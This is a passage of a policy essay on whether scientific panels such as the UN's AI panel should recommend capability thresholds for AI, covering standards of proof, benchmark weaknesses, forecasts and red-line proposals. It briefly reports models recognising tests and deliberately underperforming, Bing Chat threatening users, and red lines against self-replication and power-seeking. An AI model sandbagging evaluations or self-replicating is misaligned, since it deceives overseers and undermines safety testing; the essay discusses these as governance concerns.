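His opponents still disagree. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, holds that science advisers must make value judgements for pragmatic reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For example, an IPCC author who thinks a probability is somewhere between 60% and 70% has to choose between "likely" and "about as likely as not", or find a clumsier phrase. On the other side, Hatchwell offers a renewed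 defence of Jeffrey in *Individual values and inductive risk*.

Betz's method seems the best available to a panel, but it has two weaknesses. First, weakening a claim to make it more certain also makes it less useful, so the panel must decide how far to go. Some future model could almost certainly help somebody build a weapon, for example, but no government could set a threshold with that claim. Second, a panel that reports only what is beyond reasonable doubt may leave out serious but uncertain dangers, as the IPCC did with sea-level rise.

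The other weakness is particular to assessment panels, which rely on other people's research. A pathologist can report two readings of a slide, but a panel can do so only if somebody has published both. The disagreement about the dioxin slides became known because other groups re-examined them. If a panel found only a single company's trial of a dangerous ability, it would have to rely on the company's grading decisions, and might not know what they were.

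Still, Betz and Douglas are closer in practice than their titles suggest. Betz notes that Douglas herself recommends stating findings as conditional on normative assumptions, as in "given these values, this policy is advisable". A panel could therefore publish thresholds for several levels of risk tolerance without first settling whether science can be free of values.

### What "no conclusive evidence of danger" means

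A panel that writes that there is "no conclusive evidence" that a model is dangerous is still applying a standard of proof, even though the phrase sounds neutral, because someone has decided what would have been conclusive. The phrase also implies a default, since many readers will take it to mean that nobody needs to act yet.

Suppose researchers give 30 novices access to a model and none of them completes a dangerous laboratory procedure. If the model would enable one novice in fifty to succeed, there is a 55% chance that all 30 would fail. The trial could easily miss an ability that would matter a great deal once thousands of people had access.

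A panel could accurately write that this trial provided no conclusive evidence that the model enables novices. It could also accurately write that the trial could not rule out a success rate of nearly one in ten. A legislator would probably relax after reading only the first statement, but might ask for safeguards after reading only the second. The AI companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 followed the second, more cautious approach. They treated a failure to prove safety as a reason to act, while "no conclusive evidence" suggests that critics must first prove danger.

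On Betz's approach, the panel would report what the trial excludes at more than one standard of proof. With 95% confidence, the 30 failures exclude success rates above about 10%, and with 99% confidence they exclude only rates above about 14%. A government could use either figure in its own estimate of *p(x)*, depending on which mistake it feared more. Reporting both figures takes more words than "no conclusive evidence", but it leaves more of the decision to the government, which is responsible for making it.

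Governments could also choose the standard of proof. They could ask a panel, before it began work, to report any ability for which the evidence made serious misuse more likely than not, or, for the gravest harms, any ability that tests had failed to rule out. Governments would then be making the value judgement, much as they made the choice to study 1.5 °C. Douglas considers a more ambitious version, with people outside science making all such judgements, and concludes that the disadvantages would outweigh the benefits. Governments could set the standard of proof for a panel's main findings in its mandate, but they could hardly tell researchers how to grade every doubtful result in a laboratory trial.

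## How thin evidence about future capability affects both courses

A government can choose a standard of proof in advance, but it may have little evidence for applying that standard to models nobody has built yet. The two AI panels describe this evidence dilemma with different emphases. Bengio and colleagues see risks both in waiting and in acting too early, which may entrench measures that don't work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more weight on the harm from delay. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further when the panel's report came out, saying "The cost of waiting is rising," according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

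People draw opposite conclusions about thresholds from this dilemma. Some think a panel that can't measure a danger shouldn't name the level at which the danger begins. Others think waiting is itself a decision, so the panel should name a provisional level and revise it later. Both conclusions depend on how thin the evidence is, and some of it is much thinner than the rest.

### Weak points in the measurements

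A capability threshold needs a test that can still distinguish between models as they improve, and few tests can do this for long. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, according to the UN panel. Researchers then designed Humanity's Last Exam to be hard for AI, and the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. A threshold tied to GPQA Diamond in 2023 would now depend on a test that can barely distinguish today's best models from more capable ones.

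Scores can also be too high if a model memorised the answers during training, which is why testers increasingly keep their questions private. They can be too low if a model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests more often, and the UN panel adds that people could instruct a model to underperform. A developer would have most reason to give that instruction if its model was about to cross a threshold that triggers an expensive response, so setting a threshold could make the scores used to apply it less reliable.

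The time horizon looks more durable because it has no maximum score. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes at a 50% success rate. But measuring a long horizon requires long tasks, which are expensive to make. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

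The best models have already reached that limit. The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (May 2026) that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. This makes it hard to set a threshold in hours, because the best models have probably crossed any threshold low enough for METR to check reliably, and nobody can say with much confidence which models have crossed a higher one.

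Measurements below 16 hours are uncertain too, because nobody knows exactly how long the tasks take people. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A model measured at 16 hours might therefore have a true horizon as short as 6.4 hours. At the doubling times the UN panel cites, that difference equals five to nine months of progress. If the threshold used the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, the same correction would probably raise the horizon, by perhaps 20%.

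A horizon measured on software is also weak evidence about other work. METR (2026) found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. If that ratio held, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes in visual computer work. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. A single horizon figure could therefore greatly overstate some dangers and might understate others.

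Researchers know least about how test scores translate into harm. Leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but these tests don't show whether a novice can get the right advice from a model and follow it at a bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) addresses this question with a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. The trial had independent adjudicators and an analysis plan registered before the researchers knew who had used a model. The paper describes it as the largest public trial of its kind.

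Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and they were short or had ten participants or fewer. Even if all ten novices in such a study fail, researchers can't rule out a success rate of one in four at the usual 95% confidence. The larger trial improves on these studies, but it tested models from mid-2025, and companies had released stronger ones by the time its results appeared.

Risk models can't yet fill this gap. Jackson and colleagues compare them with the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which divided a nuclear accident into smaller failures and gave each a probability. This method works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system may fail. General-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings, and most work on catastrophic AI scenarios remains qualitative because there are few methods for attaching probabilities. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling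 by developers without defining the term.

### How quickly an assessment ages

Even good measurements go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. By July, the UN panel put the number using conversational AI at over a billion.

Some of the July figures are already out of date too. The panel put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion, but it had passed $65 billion by the end of that month, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026).

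The panel also reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. That score was for the three easier tiers. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier, and Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, declared that tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch had by then addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). The panel's chart ends in May, so the 88% score came from the uncorrected problems.

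Newer data do not always show faster progress. Epoch also combines about 40 benchmarks into a single index. The panel's chart shows leading models gaining 15.3 points a year on this index since April 2024, up from 8.1 before, and the panel wrote that progress was "potentially accelerating". This September, Epoch put the gain since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, which is fast but shows no sign of further acceleration.

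The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a test in which AI agents outperformed human researchers on engineering tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. It warned that these results were "a floor, not a ceiling" because models had since improved. It says its next annual report is meant to inform a UN dialogue in May 2027. If time horizons keep doubling every four to seven months, they will be roughly three to six times as long by then as they were in July. A panel that recommended a threshold once a year would need a measure that still worked over that range, or a way to change the threshold between reports.

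### What forecasts can add

A panel setting thresholds for models that don't exist yet would depend on forecasts, many of which have been too cautious. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted, according to the UN panel. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

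Extending past trends would have come closer but would still have underestimated the pace of progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that the pace may have quickened in 2024. In the UN panel's chart, the doubling time since October 2024 is 4.6 months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

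Forecasts of more general abilities are much further apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In a July 2026 list of questions on the website Metaculus, the forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. Part of the gap comes from definitions, as the institute's demanding standard requires AI to outperform professionals in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. But it would be hard to base a threshold on either date without deciding which group to believe.

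Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will cause progress to plateau before 2030, and also plausible that progress will accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. In their summary, they don't say which is more likely. A threshold that assumed rapid progress might be needlessly strict if progress plateaus, and one that assumed a plateau might come too late if progress accelerates.

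More accurate forecasts of capability might not resolve much of the disagreement about AI's effects. The UN panel describes a large survey on AI's contribution to American productivity growth, in which the vast majority of expert disagreement remained even when the experts assumed the same AI progress. Nobody has shown that this is also true of dangerous uses. If it is, a panel could forecast capability perfectly and still not know at what level of capability harm begins.

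### Whether weak measurement is a reason for silence

These weaknesses are a good reason not to recommend an exact number. Suppose a panel recommended halting development at a time horizon of 16 hours. The panel could not tell whether a model measured at 16 hours had reached the threshold, so a government that ordered a halt might do so unnecessarily. The measure might also stop working before a legislature had finished debating the threshold.

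Even with thin evidence, a panel could recommend a threshold as a wide range and explain why it is wide. An error of 60% matters a great deal for a model near a threshold but hardly at all for one ten times past it. Declining to name a threshold doesn't avoid relying on weak evidence, since developers already decide which models to restrict using tests with the same faults.

Evidence is short partly because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist, and partly because companies choose what to test and what to publish. People who argue for silence also tend to treat the whole shortage as fixed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments which demand a lot of evidence before they regulate can make that evidence harder to get.

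Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft launched in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the choices that had led to them, so other researchers could not learn from the episode. They also warn against relying on a clean record. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before it exploded, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. An AI panel that waited for a catastrophe to confirm its concerns would make a similar mistake.

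Demands for more evidence attract the most suspicion when they come from companies with something to lose. In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, affected industries insisted there was not yet enough evidence to act. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". These examples show that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that it is unreasonable in the case of AI. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence on AI and biological weapons is much weaker.

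### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule about nutrition labels concerns process. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because many of those rules produce the missing evidence.

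They propose 15 measures of this kind, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. None requires a government to decide beforehand which risk is the most serious. In February 2025, they compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US, and found room for improvement in all seven. For example, none had given courts the power to compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors'.

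Their main target is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found its milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague for anyone to know when governments had met them. They also objected that five of the seventeen authors had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show whether the proposed standard is too high.

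The seventeen authors and three new colleagues wrote about the subject again in the summer of 2025, this time with a statement of several authors' company ties. They agreed that industries had exploited uncertainty in the past, citing tobacco and fossil fuels. They also asked governments to make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, to encourage testing before release, to monitor harm afterwards and to protect outside researchers from legal threats. Most of this is process regulation, so the two groups now agree much more than the titles of their papers suggest.

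They still differ over how to choose which developers a rule covers. Bommasani's group warns against relying entirely on computing power or training cost, which are poor guides to risk. Casper and colleagues agree but would still use them to decide who must register a model, because a mistake would only cause some unnecessary paperwork. Their reasoning seems right for registration but wrong for a ban, where the same mistake could keep a harmless product off the market.

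Bommasani's group also places more emphasis on marginal risk and on defences that don't depend on how capable AI becomes, such as controls on companies that sell biological materials. A panel could report the evidence for such defences without naming a capability level. Governments that adopted them would depend less on choosing the right capability threshold, but would still need one if models kept improving.

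An assessment panel can write a report despite this disagreement. Casper and Bommasani both belonged to the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, along with other researchers who disagree about how serious the risks are. But they would find it harder to agree on a threshold, because supporting one means committing to a standard of proof and a response.

### What a provisional threshold would need

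Waiting for better evidence has consequences, as its critics say, but so does acting on thin evidence. Deciding whether to set a provisional threshold therefore requires comparing the likely harm from each mistake. The UN panel observes that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible", which favours caution about releasing a model's weights, because nobody can recall them. A government can lift a restriction later, but patients who missed a useful treatment in the meantime may not get another chance.

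Cheap precautions are worth taking at a lower probability of harm, and they also need less evidence. A panel might suggest requiring outside testing of a model with an eight-hour horizon and requiring its developer to publish the results. METR can measure that horizon, though imperfectly. If the threshold turned out to be too low, developers would have paid for some unnecessary tests. A threshold at which development must stop would need much better evidence than anyone has now.

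Bommasani's group suggests that governments could also limit the damage from uncertainty by adopting if-then rules like those in developers' safety frameworks. People who expect a dangerous ability next year and people who expect it in 2040 can then support the same rule. This works only if they also agree on what would count as evidence, and the results of existing tests are often open to dispute. For instance, a developer whose model failed a safety test might say the task was unrealistic.

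A provisional threshold would also need an expiry date, or at least somebody responsible for revising it. Thresholds tend to remain after the reasons for them no longer hold, as the history of the 2 °C limit shows. Lowering a threshold would anger the companies that had planned around it, and raising it would look reckless, so leaving it alone would be easiest. An expiry date would force a decision, but if governments failed to agree on a new threshold, there might be none for a while.

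Companies may object that testing and disclosure rules are a first step towards bans. Casper and colleagues reply that any later ban would come from people acting on what the rules had revealed, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information about the products it uses. Their reply is persuasive as long as the information is accurate. But if models underperform when they detect a test, compulsory testing could produce a long series of reassuring results, and governments might then relax safeguards they should have kept.

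## The case for panels recommending specific lines

There are four main arguments for having an assessment panel recommend provisional thresholds. Developers will otherwise keep setting them, most governments can't test models themselves, rival governments need a common number to agree on, and a slower process may take too long. The people who make these arguments mostly want thresholds or red lines to exist, and they say less about who should choose them. None of the main proposals would let a panel set a single number on its own authority.

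### Developers' thresholds as the default

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including former heads of state and OpenAI's chief scientist. Bengio and Ressa, who now co-chair the UN's AI panel, both signed, as did the scientific lead of the International AI Safety Report. The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They want the agreement to build on companies' voluntary commitments and hold all providers of advanced AI to "shared thresholds".

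The UN's panel has remarked that each developer is currently held to its own thresholds. Developers also profit from the models those thresholds would restrict. If a panel describes the risks but recommends no threshold, legislators looking for one will find mainly those the companies set. Competition may also lead companies to loosen their thresholds over time. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, warns of a "race to the bottom" in which companies and countries put speed before safety.

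Even independent experts look to the companies' thresholds as a starting point. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers' safety frameworks could lead to industry-wide agreement on which risks to track and how to measure them, ideally with outside auditors. But they warn against letting a company decide for itself whether a rule applies to it. An earlier AI rule in New York left that decision to the companies, and few appear to have complied.

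The argument is right that companies benefit when a panel recommends no thresholds, but a recommendation binds nobody. The companies' own thresholds would remain in place until a government replaced them. Governments have already accepted this task, since 27 countries and the EU committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to identifying risk thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation. If they have been slow to do so, the lack of a scientific recommendation may not be the main reason.

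A panel could also weaken the companies' control over the default threshold without recommending one itself. It could compare the companies' thresholds and estimate how much risk each one allows, which would be awkward for the most lenient developer. Companies would have to disclose much more than they do now for this to work, though a panel would need the same information to recommend its own threshold.

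### Governments that can't test models

Only a few governments can test frontier models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list AI safety institutes or similar bodies in six countries and the EU, and mention five Chinese institutions that together do comparable work. Most other governments would struggle to estimate how likely a given capability is to cause harm, let alone weigh that harm against the drawbacks of a restriction. A panel that gave them only evidence would leave them with a calculation they don't have the staff to do.

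The UN already uses a threshold for famine risk to help countries in a similar position. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University describes the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a five-level scale that UN staff use to assess the risk of famine in highly vulnerable countries. Passing level 2 can trigger intervention. She thinks this approach particularly helps countries with less experience or fewer resources, and makes it easier to compare countries.

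Fournier-Tombs wants the UN's panel to remain neutral on specific policies, and she doesn't propose a danger level for AI herself. She expects the panel to begin with global risks and suggests that observatories at the OECD and UNESCO could monitor individual countries. She notes that countries already differ greatly in how much risk they face and how much they will accept, and she thinks a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk. That is plausible for biased hiring software but not for an engineered pandemic, which could reach countries where hardly anyone uses AI. The countries least able to set a threshold may therefore still have a strong interest in one for the gravest harms.

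Still, the comparison with famine has limits. A high level on the food scale can bring a country aid, which is easier to accept than a restriction on a product. And a ministry that can't test models can't tell which ones have crossed a threshold, even if a panel specifies the threshold exactly. It would need a list of models with trustworthy test results, which requires testers. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal for regional institutes to support governments without their own. Such institutes would probably help the ministry more than a recommended threshold would.

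### The Oxford proposal

In April 2025, while governments were negotiating the design of the UN's panel, researchers linked to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed that the panel work on thresholds. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each. The group on capabilities and risks could agree on a definition of risk and "provide possible thresholds for evaluating capabilities and risk". It would draw on the work of AI safety institutes and on risk management in other industries, and Britain's institute would serve as vice-chair.

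A separate committee of experts, with no direct ties to industry or government, would write an annual report from the working groups' findings. An advisory council of 40 member states would then approve the report, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not. Any state could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 votes. No single government could delete a threshold from the report, and readers would see which governments had objected to it. At the IPCC, by contrast, one or two governments can hold up a passage until the others give in.

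The council would vote only on the annual report. The expert committee would approve the working groups' reports by a two-thirds majority, but each group could publish its twice-yearly findings as a preliminary draft once its own members had approved them by consensus. A possible threshold might therefore become public before any government had voted.

Morse and colleagues don't say whether the group should recommend one of its "possible thresholds" or what should happen when a model reaches one. They want the panel's work to be "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden". A set of thresholds, each for a stated risk tolerance, would fit that description much better than one recommended number, so the proposal belongs at step 3 or 4 on the five-step scale from reporting to recommending. The UN chose a different design, with 40 individual experts and no council of states,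 so its panel has no procedure for showing how many governments support a threshold.

### A common number for rivals

Rival governments might each accept several possible limits and still fail to agree on one. A panel's recommendation can give them a focal point, an option that each side expects the other to choose because it stands out. Suppose one government prefers a threshold at a time horizon of 16 hours and its rival prefers 64, but both would accept anything in between rather than have no limit. If a panel recommends 32 hours, that becomes an obvious place to settle. A threshold of 30 or 40 hours might have worked equally well, so the panel's choice can be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

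The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* relies on part of this argument. It describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", because even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders. Its examples include a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Another example is close to a capability threshold, since it would ban manipulating large populations with systems that persuade better than human experts. But the campaign endorses no specific line and leaves the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

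Scientists from rival countries have already agreed on some lines. The International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Beijing in March 2024, and 24 experts signed a statement with five red lines, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) reported that the lines included bans on AI that improves or copies itself and on AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction. Another line concerned cyberattacks.

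The signatories compared their aim to the scientific and governmental coordination that helped prevent nuclear war, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. On the second day they presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The signatories wanted domestic regulation and international collaboration to enforce the lines, according to AGORA's summary of the statement, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024). Bengio was already chairing the International AI Safety Report, but its rule against specific policy recommendations did not apply to the Beijing meeting, which was separate from the report.

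The Beijing list seems to have served as a loose focal point. The World Economic Forum (2025) referred to the Beijing statement and gave similar examples of lines AI systems must not cross, including unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems. According to Tsinghua University, participants at a later meeting of the dialogues in Venice also discussed early warning thresholds.

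These lines mostly name kinds of behaviour, which would still have to be defined precisely enough to test. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests marking what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then studying cases to narrow the grey area between them. This should be fairly easy for self-replication but harder for "power-seeking", because a system that obtains more computing power for a harmless task might count. The post makes policymakers, regulators and experts jointly responsible for drawing the boundaries, and developers responsible for proving that their systems stay within them. It concedes that developers probably can't prove this for many current language models. Applied strictly, such a rule might stop much of today's AI industry, and rival governments would be unlikely to see that as a minimum they could all accept.

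Experts have agreed much less on where to set thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements, most of which base their threshold on the computing power used to train a model. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10<sup>21</sup> operations, while the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10<sup>25</sup>, 10,000 times as much. Two other proposals use 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The thresholds differ partly because they trigger different responses. Some proposals would require testing above the threshold, while others would allow only an international laboratory to continue.

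This spread could mean that governments need a neutral body to choose a number. But a panel that picked one of these figures would be siding with some experts, and the others might not see its choice as neutral.

A focal point can help governments agree on a limit, but it doesn't help them check whether others are respecting it. They need such checks if each would gain by secretly exceeding the limit while its rival kept to it. Limits on computing power are easier to check because inspectors can track chips and look for large data centres. Nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether the model inside can help a novice make a weapon, so a capability threshold would be harder to enforce between rivals, even if it reflected the danger better.

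The number would also have to change as the technology improved. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet at least once a year to review their threshold, and other researchers want compute thresholds reviewed as often as every couple of months. Each review could reopen the bargaining that the focal point was meant to settle. Governments could agree in advance to accept whatever number the panel chose next, but that would require far more trust than accepting a number they had already seen.

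### Whether a recommendation would save time

At the Seoul summit, the chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, quoted the finding of Bengio's panel that AI's future is "remarkably uncertain". He took this as a reason for caution and for urgent agreement on red lines. The panel had not said what governments should do about the uncertainty.

The history of climate policy makes his impatience understandable. The IPCC began work in 1988, but governments did not put a temperature limit in a treaty until 2015. A much shorter delay would matter in AI, where models' time horizons have been doubling within months. A panel that recommended a threshold with its first evidence might let governments skip one stage of the process.

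Morse and colleagues want a new report every year, much more often than the IPCC produces a full assessment. One reason they prefer a two-thirds vote to full consensus is that timely publication matters more in a fast-moving field. Their procedure would give governments a threshold sooner, but governments could still be slow to act on it.

The lack of a number contributed little to the climate delay. European ministers adopted 2 °C a year after the German advisory council proposed it, and governments then spent much of the next two decades arguing over who should cut emissions and who should pay. With a recommended threshold, governments negotiating over AI would still have to agree on inspections, penalties and what each country would give up. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set a deadline for such an agreement of the end of 2026, less than three months away. The nearest result so far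 may be the September declaration on human control by 22 countries, which is far from an enforceable worldwide agreement.

Treaties can move faster if governments first sign a framework convention with general duties and add the details in later protocols, as they did with the 1992 climate convention. Scholefield and colleagues cite advice to list the planned protocols for AI at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them. They themselves propose a treaty that requires audits above a compute threshold, which AI safety institutes would set and revise. They think these institutes are best placed to do so, and would let them add other measures to the threshold.

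Governments have delegated such numbers before. The EU's AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for revising its compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor rescinded, gave the same task to the commerce secretary. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have given it to a state agency, but the governor vetoed the bill. A testing institute can examine a new model within weeks and propose a change, which an assessment panel that reports once a year can't do. The need for speed is therefore a better argument for giving thresholds to a standing technical body than to a panel.

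### Recommending how to choose a threshold

Experts can also advise on how to choose a threshold without choosing its value. In September 2024, for example, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to help the state develop an approach to AI, including suitable guardrails. No rule barred them from being prescriptive. In the working group's final report, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues compared four kinds of threshold, each with an example from existing law, but they proposed no value for a threshold and took no position on any bill.

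| What the threshold measures | Example from existing law | The report's view of its use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its number of employees | US firms with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury records | Generally undesirable, because small companies can build influential and risky models |
| The cost of the model, such as its training compute | US plants need an air-pollution permit above 100 or 250 tons a year | Not to be used alone, but possibly useful as a first filter |
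| The model itself, such as its test results | Accessible parts of US children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising for managing misuse, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
| The model's impact, such as its number of users | The EU scrutinises online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users more closely | Promising for widespread harms, but developers may not know how widely people use their models |

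Their main advice is to start from what a rule is for. A legislature that wants to prevent misuse should look at dangerous abilities, and one that wants to protect start-ups should look at company size. The legislature should then ask how easily people can measure the chosen quantity, whether outsiders can check it, and when it becomes known. Timing is a weakness of capability thresholds. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it gets a model's test results only after development, too late to trigger duties about how it trains that model.

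Bommasani and colleagues leave the choice of both the measure and the number to policymakers, and want them to be able to replace either. This was probably wise. Legislators could limit lead to 100 parts per million because laboratories know how to measure lead, but no test of dangerous AI capabilities is nearly as well established.

Bommasani, one of the California report's two lead writers, distinguishes the scientists' role from the rest of policymaking in his proposal for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. He wants the conference to build scientific consensus on matters that affect policy, beginning with a standing working group, a track for relevant papers, and debates accompanied by surveys. One of his two examples is threshold design. Researchers would consider which measures deserve attention and how to trade accuracy against ease of measurement. Usage figures, for instance,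 can reflect risk well but may be hard to obtain. He doesn't ask researchers to agree on a threshold value. His other example is the choice of tests, where he says the full policy depends on matters beyond science, such as how heavy a burden to put on companies.

Bommasani, writing before the UN's panel existed, would not give this work to the International AI Safety Report, which already takes more than a hundred people many months to write. But NeurIPS depends extensively on AI industry funding, so people who distrust developers' own thresholds might also distrust the conference's advice. He thinks the conference could manage this dependence the way it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest.

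He also acknowledges that groups seeking consensus tend to play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. His method might therefore work better for choosing how to measure ordinary cybersecurity skill than for deciding which signs of a possible catastrophe to track.

If a panel recommended how to measure a capability but not where to set the threshold, governments would at least have a common unit for comparing models and negotiating limits. That would still be a recommendation, and it could favour developers whose models did well on the chosen test, but the panel would not have to decide how much risk the public should accept.

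## What recommending could cost in legitimacy and credibility

A panel that recommended a threshold would risk losing both legitimacy and credibility. A body has legitimacy when other people accept that it is entitled to decide something, and credibility when they believe what its members report. Most people believe what doctors tell them about alcohol and the liver, for example, but few would let doctors decide who may drink.

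In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke describes a tension between legitimacy and credibility. Governments accept institutions as legitimate when they respond to government priorities and represent different national circumstances. Scientists earn credibility through rigorous methods and the freedom to report what governments do not want to hear. Too much government involvement damages credibility, but policymakers may find the results irrelevant if scientists work in complete isolation.

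### American opposition to the UN's panel

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the UN's panel by 117 votes to 2. Desmarais, in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, reported that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. About 70 of the UN's 193 member states cast no vote, so support was broad but far from universal.

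The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, and that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. Her complaint was about legitimacy, since she disputed the UN's right to act rather than the science. Two American academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel despite their government's vote.

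The United States accused the UN of trying to regulate AI before the panel had published a report, even though the panel's mandate already ruled out prescription. One could conclude that restraint gained the panel nothing, and that if a government will object whatever the panel writes, the panel might as well recommend a threshold.

But this argument leaves out the 117 votes in favour, some of which restraint may have helped to win. China and Russia agreed to appoint a panel that cannot tell them which AI systems to allow, and nobody knows how they would have voted on one with that power. A recommended threshold would also make Lovelace's accusation more plausible, and governments that had defended the panel as purely scientific would find it harder to keep doing so.

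Who the opponents are also matters more than how many there are. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies, so a threshold that the US government rejected would have little force over most of the developers it was meant for. A recommendation might not lose the panel many more votes, but it could harden the opposition of the US government, whose cooperation the panel needs most. American policy may change, however. Desmarais cites President Trump's preference for minimal regulation as part of the background, and a later administration might find a recommended threshold useful.

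Governments are also wary of UN agencies. Oweke writes that the agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and sometimes lobby governments to strengthen their positions. Governments therefore wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative and logistical help. If the panel recommended a threshold that a UN agency would administer, some governments would probably suspect that the agency had influenced the recommendation.

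### Winning acceptance by involving governments

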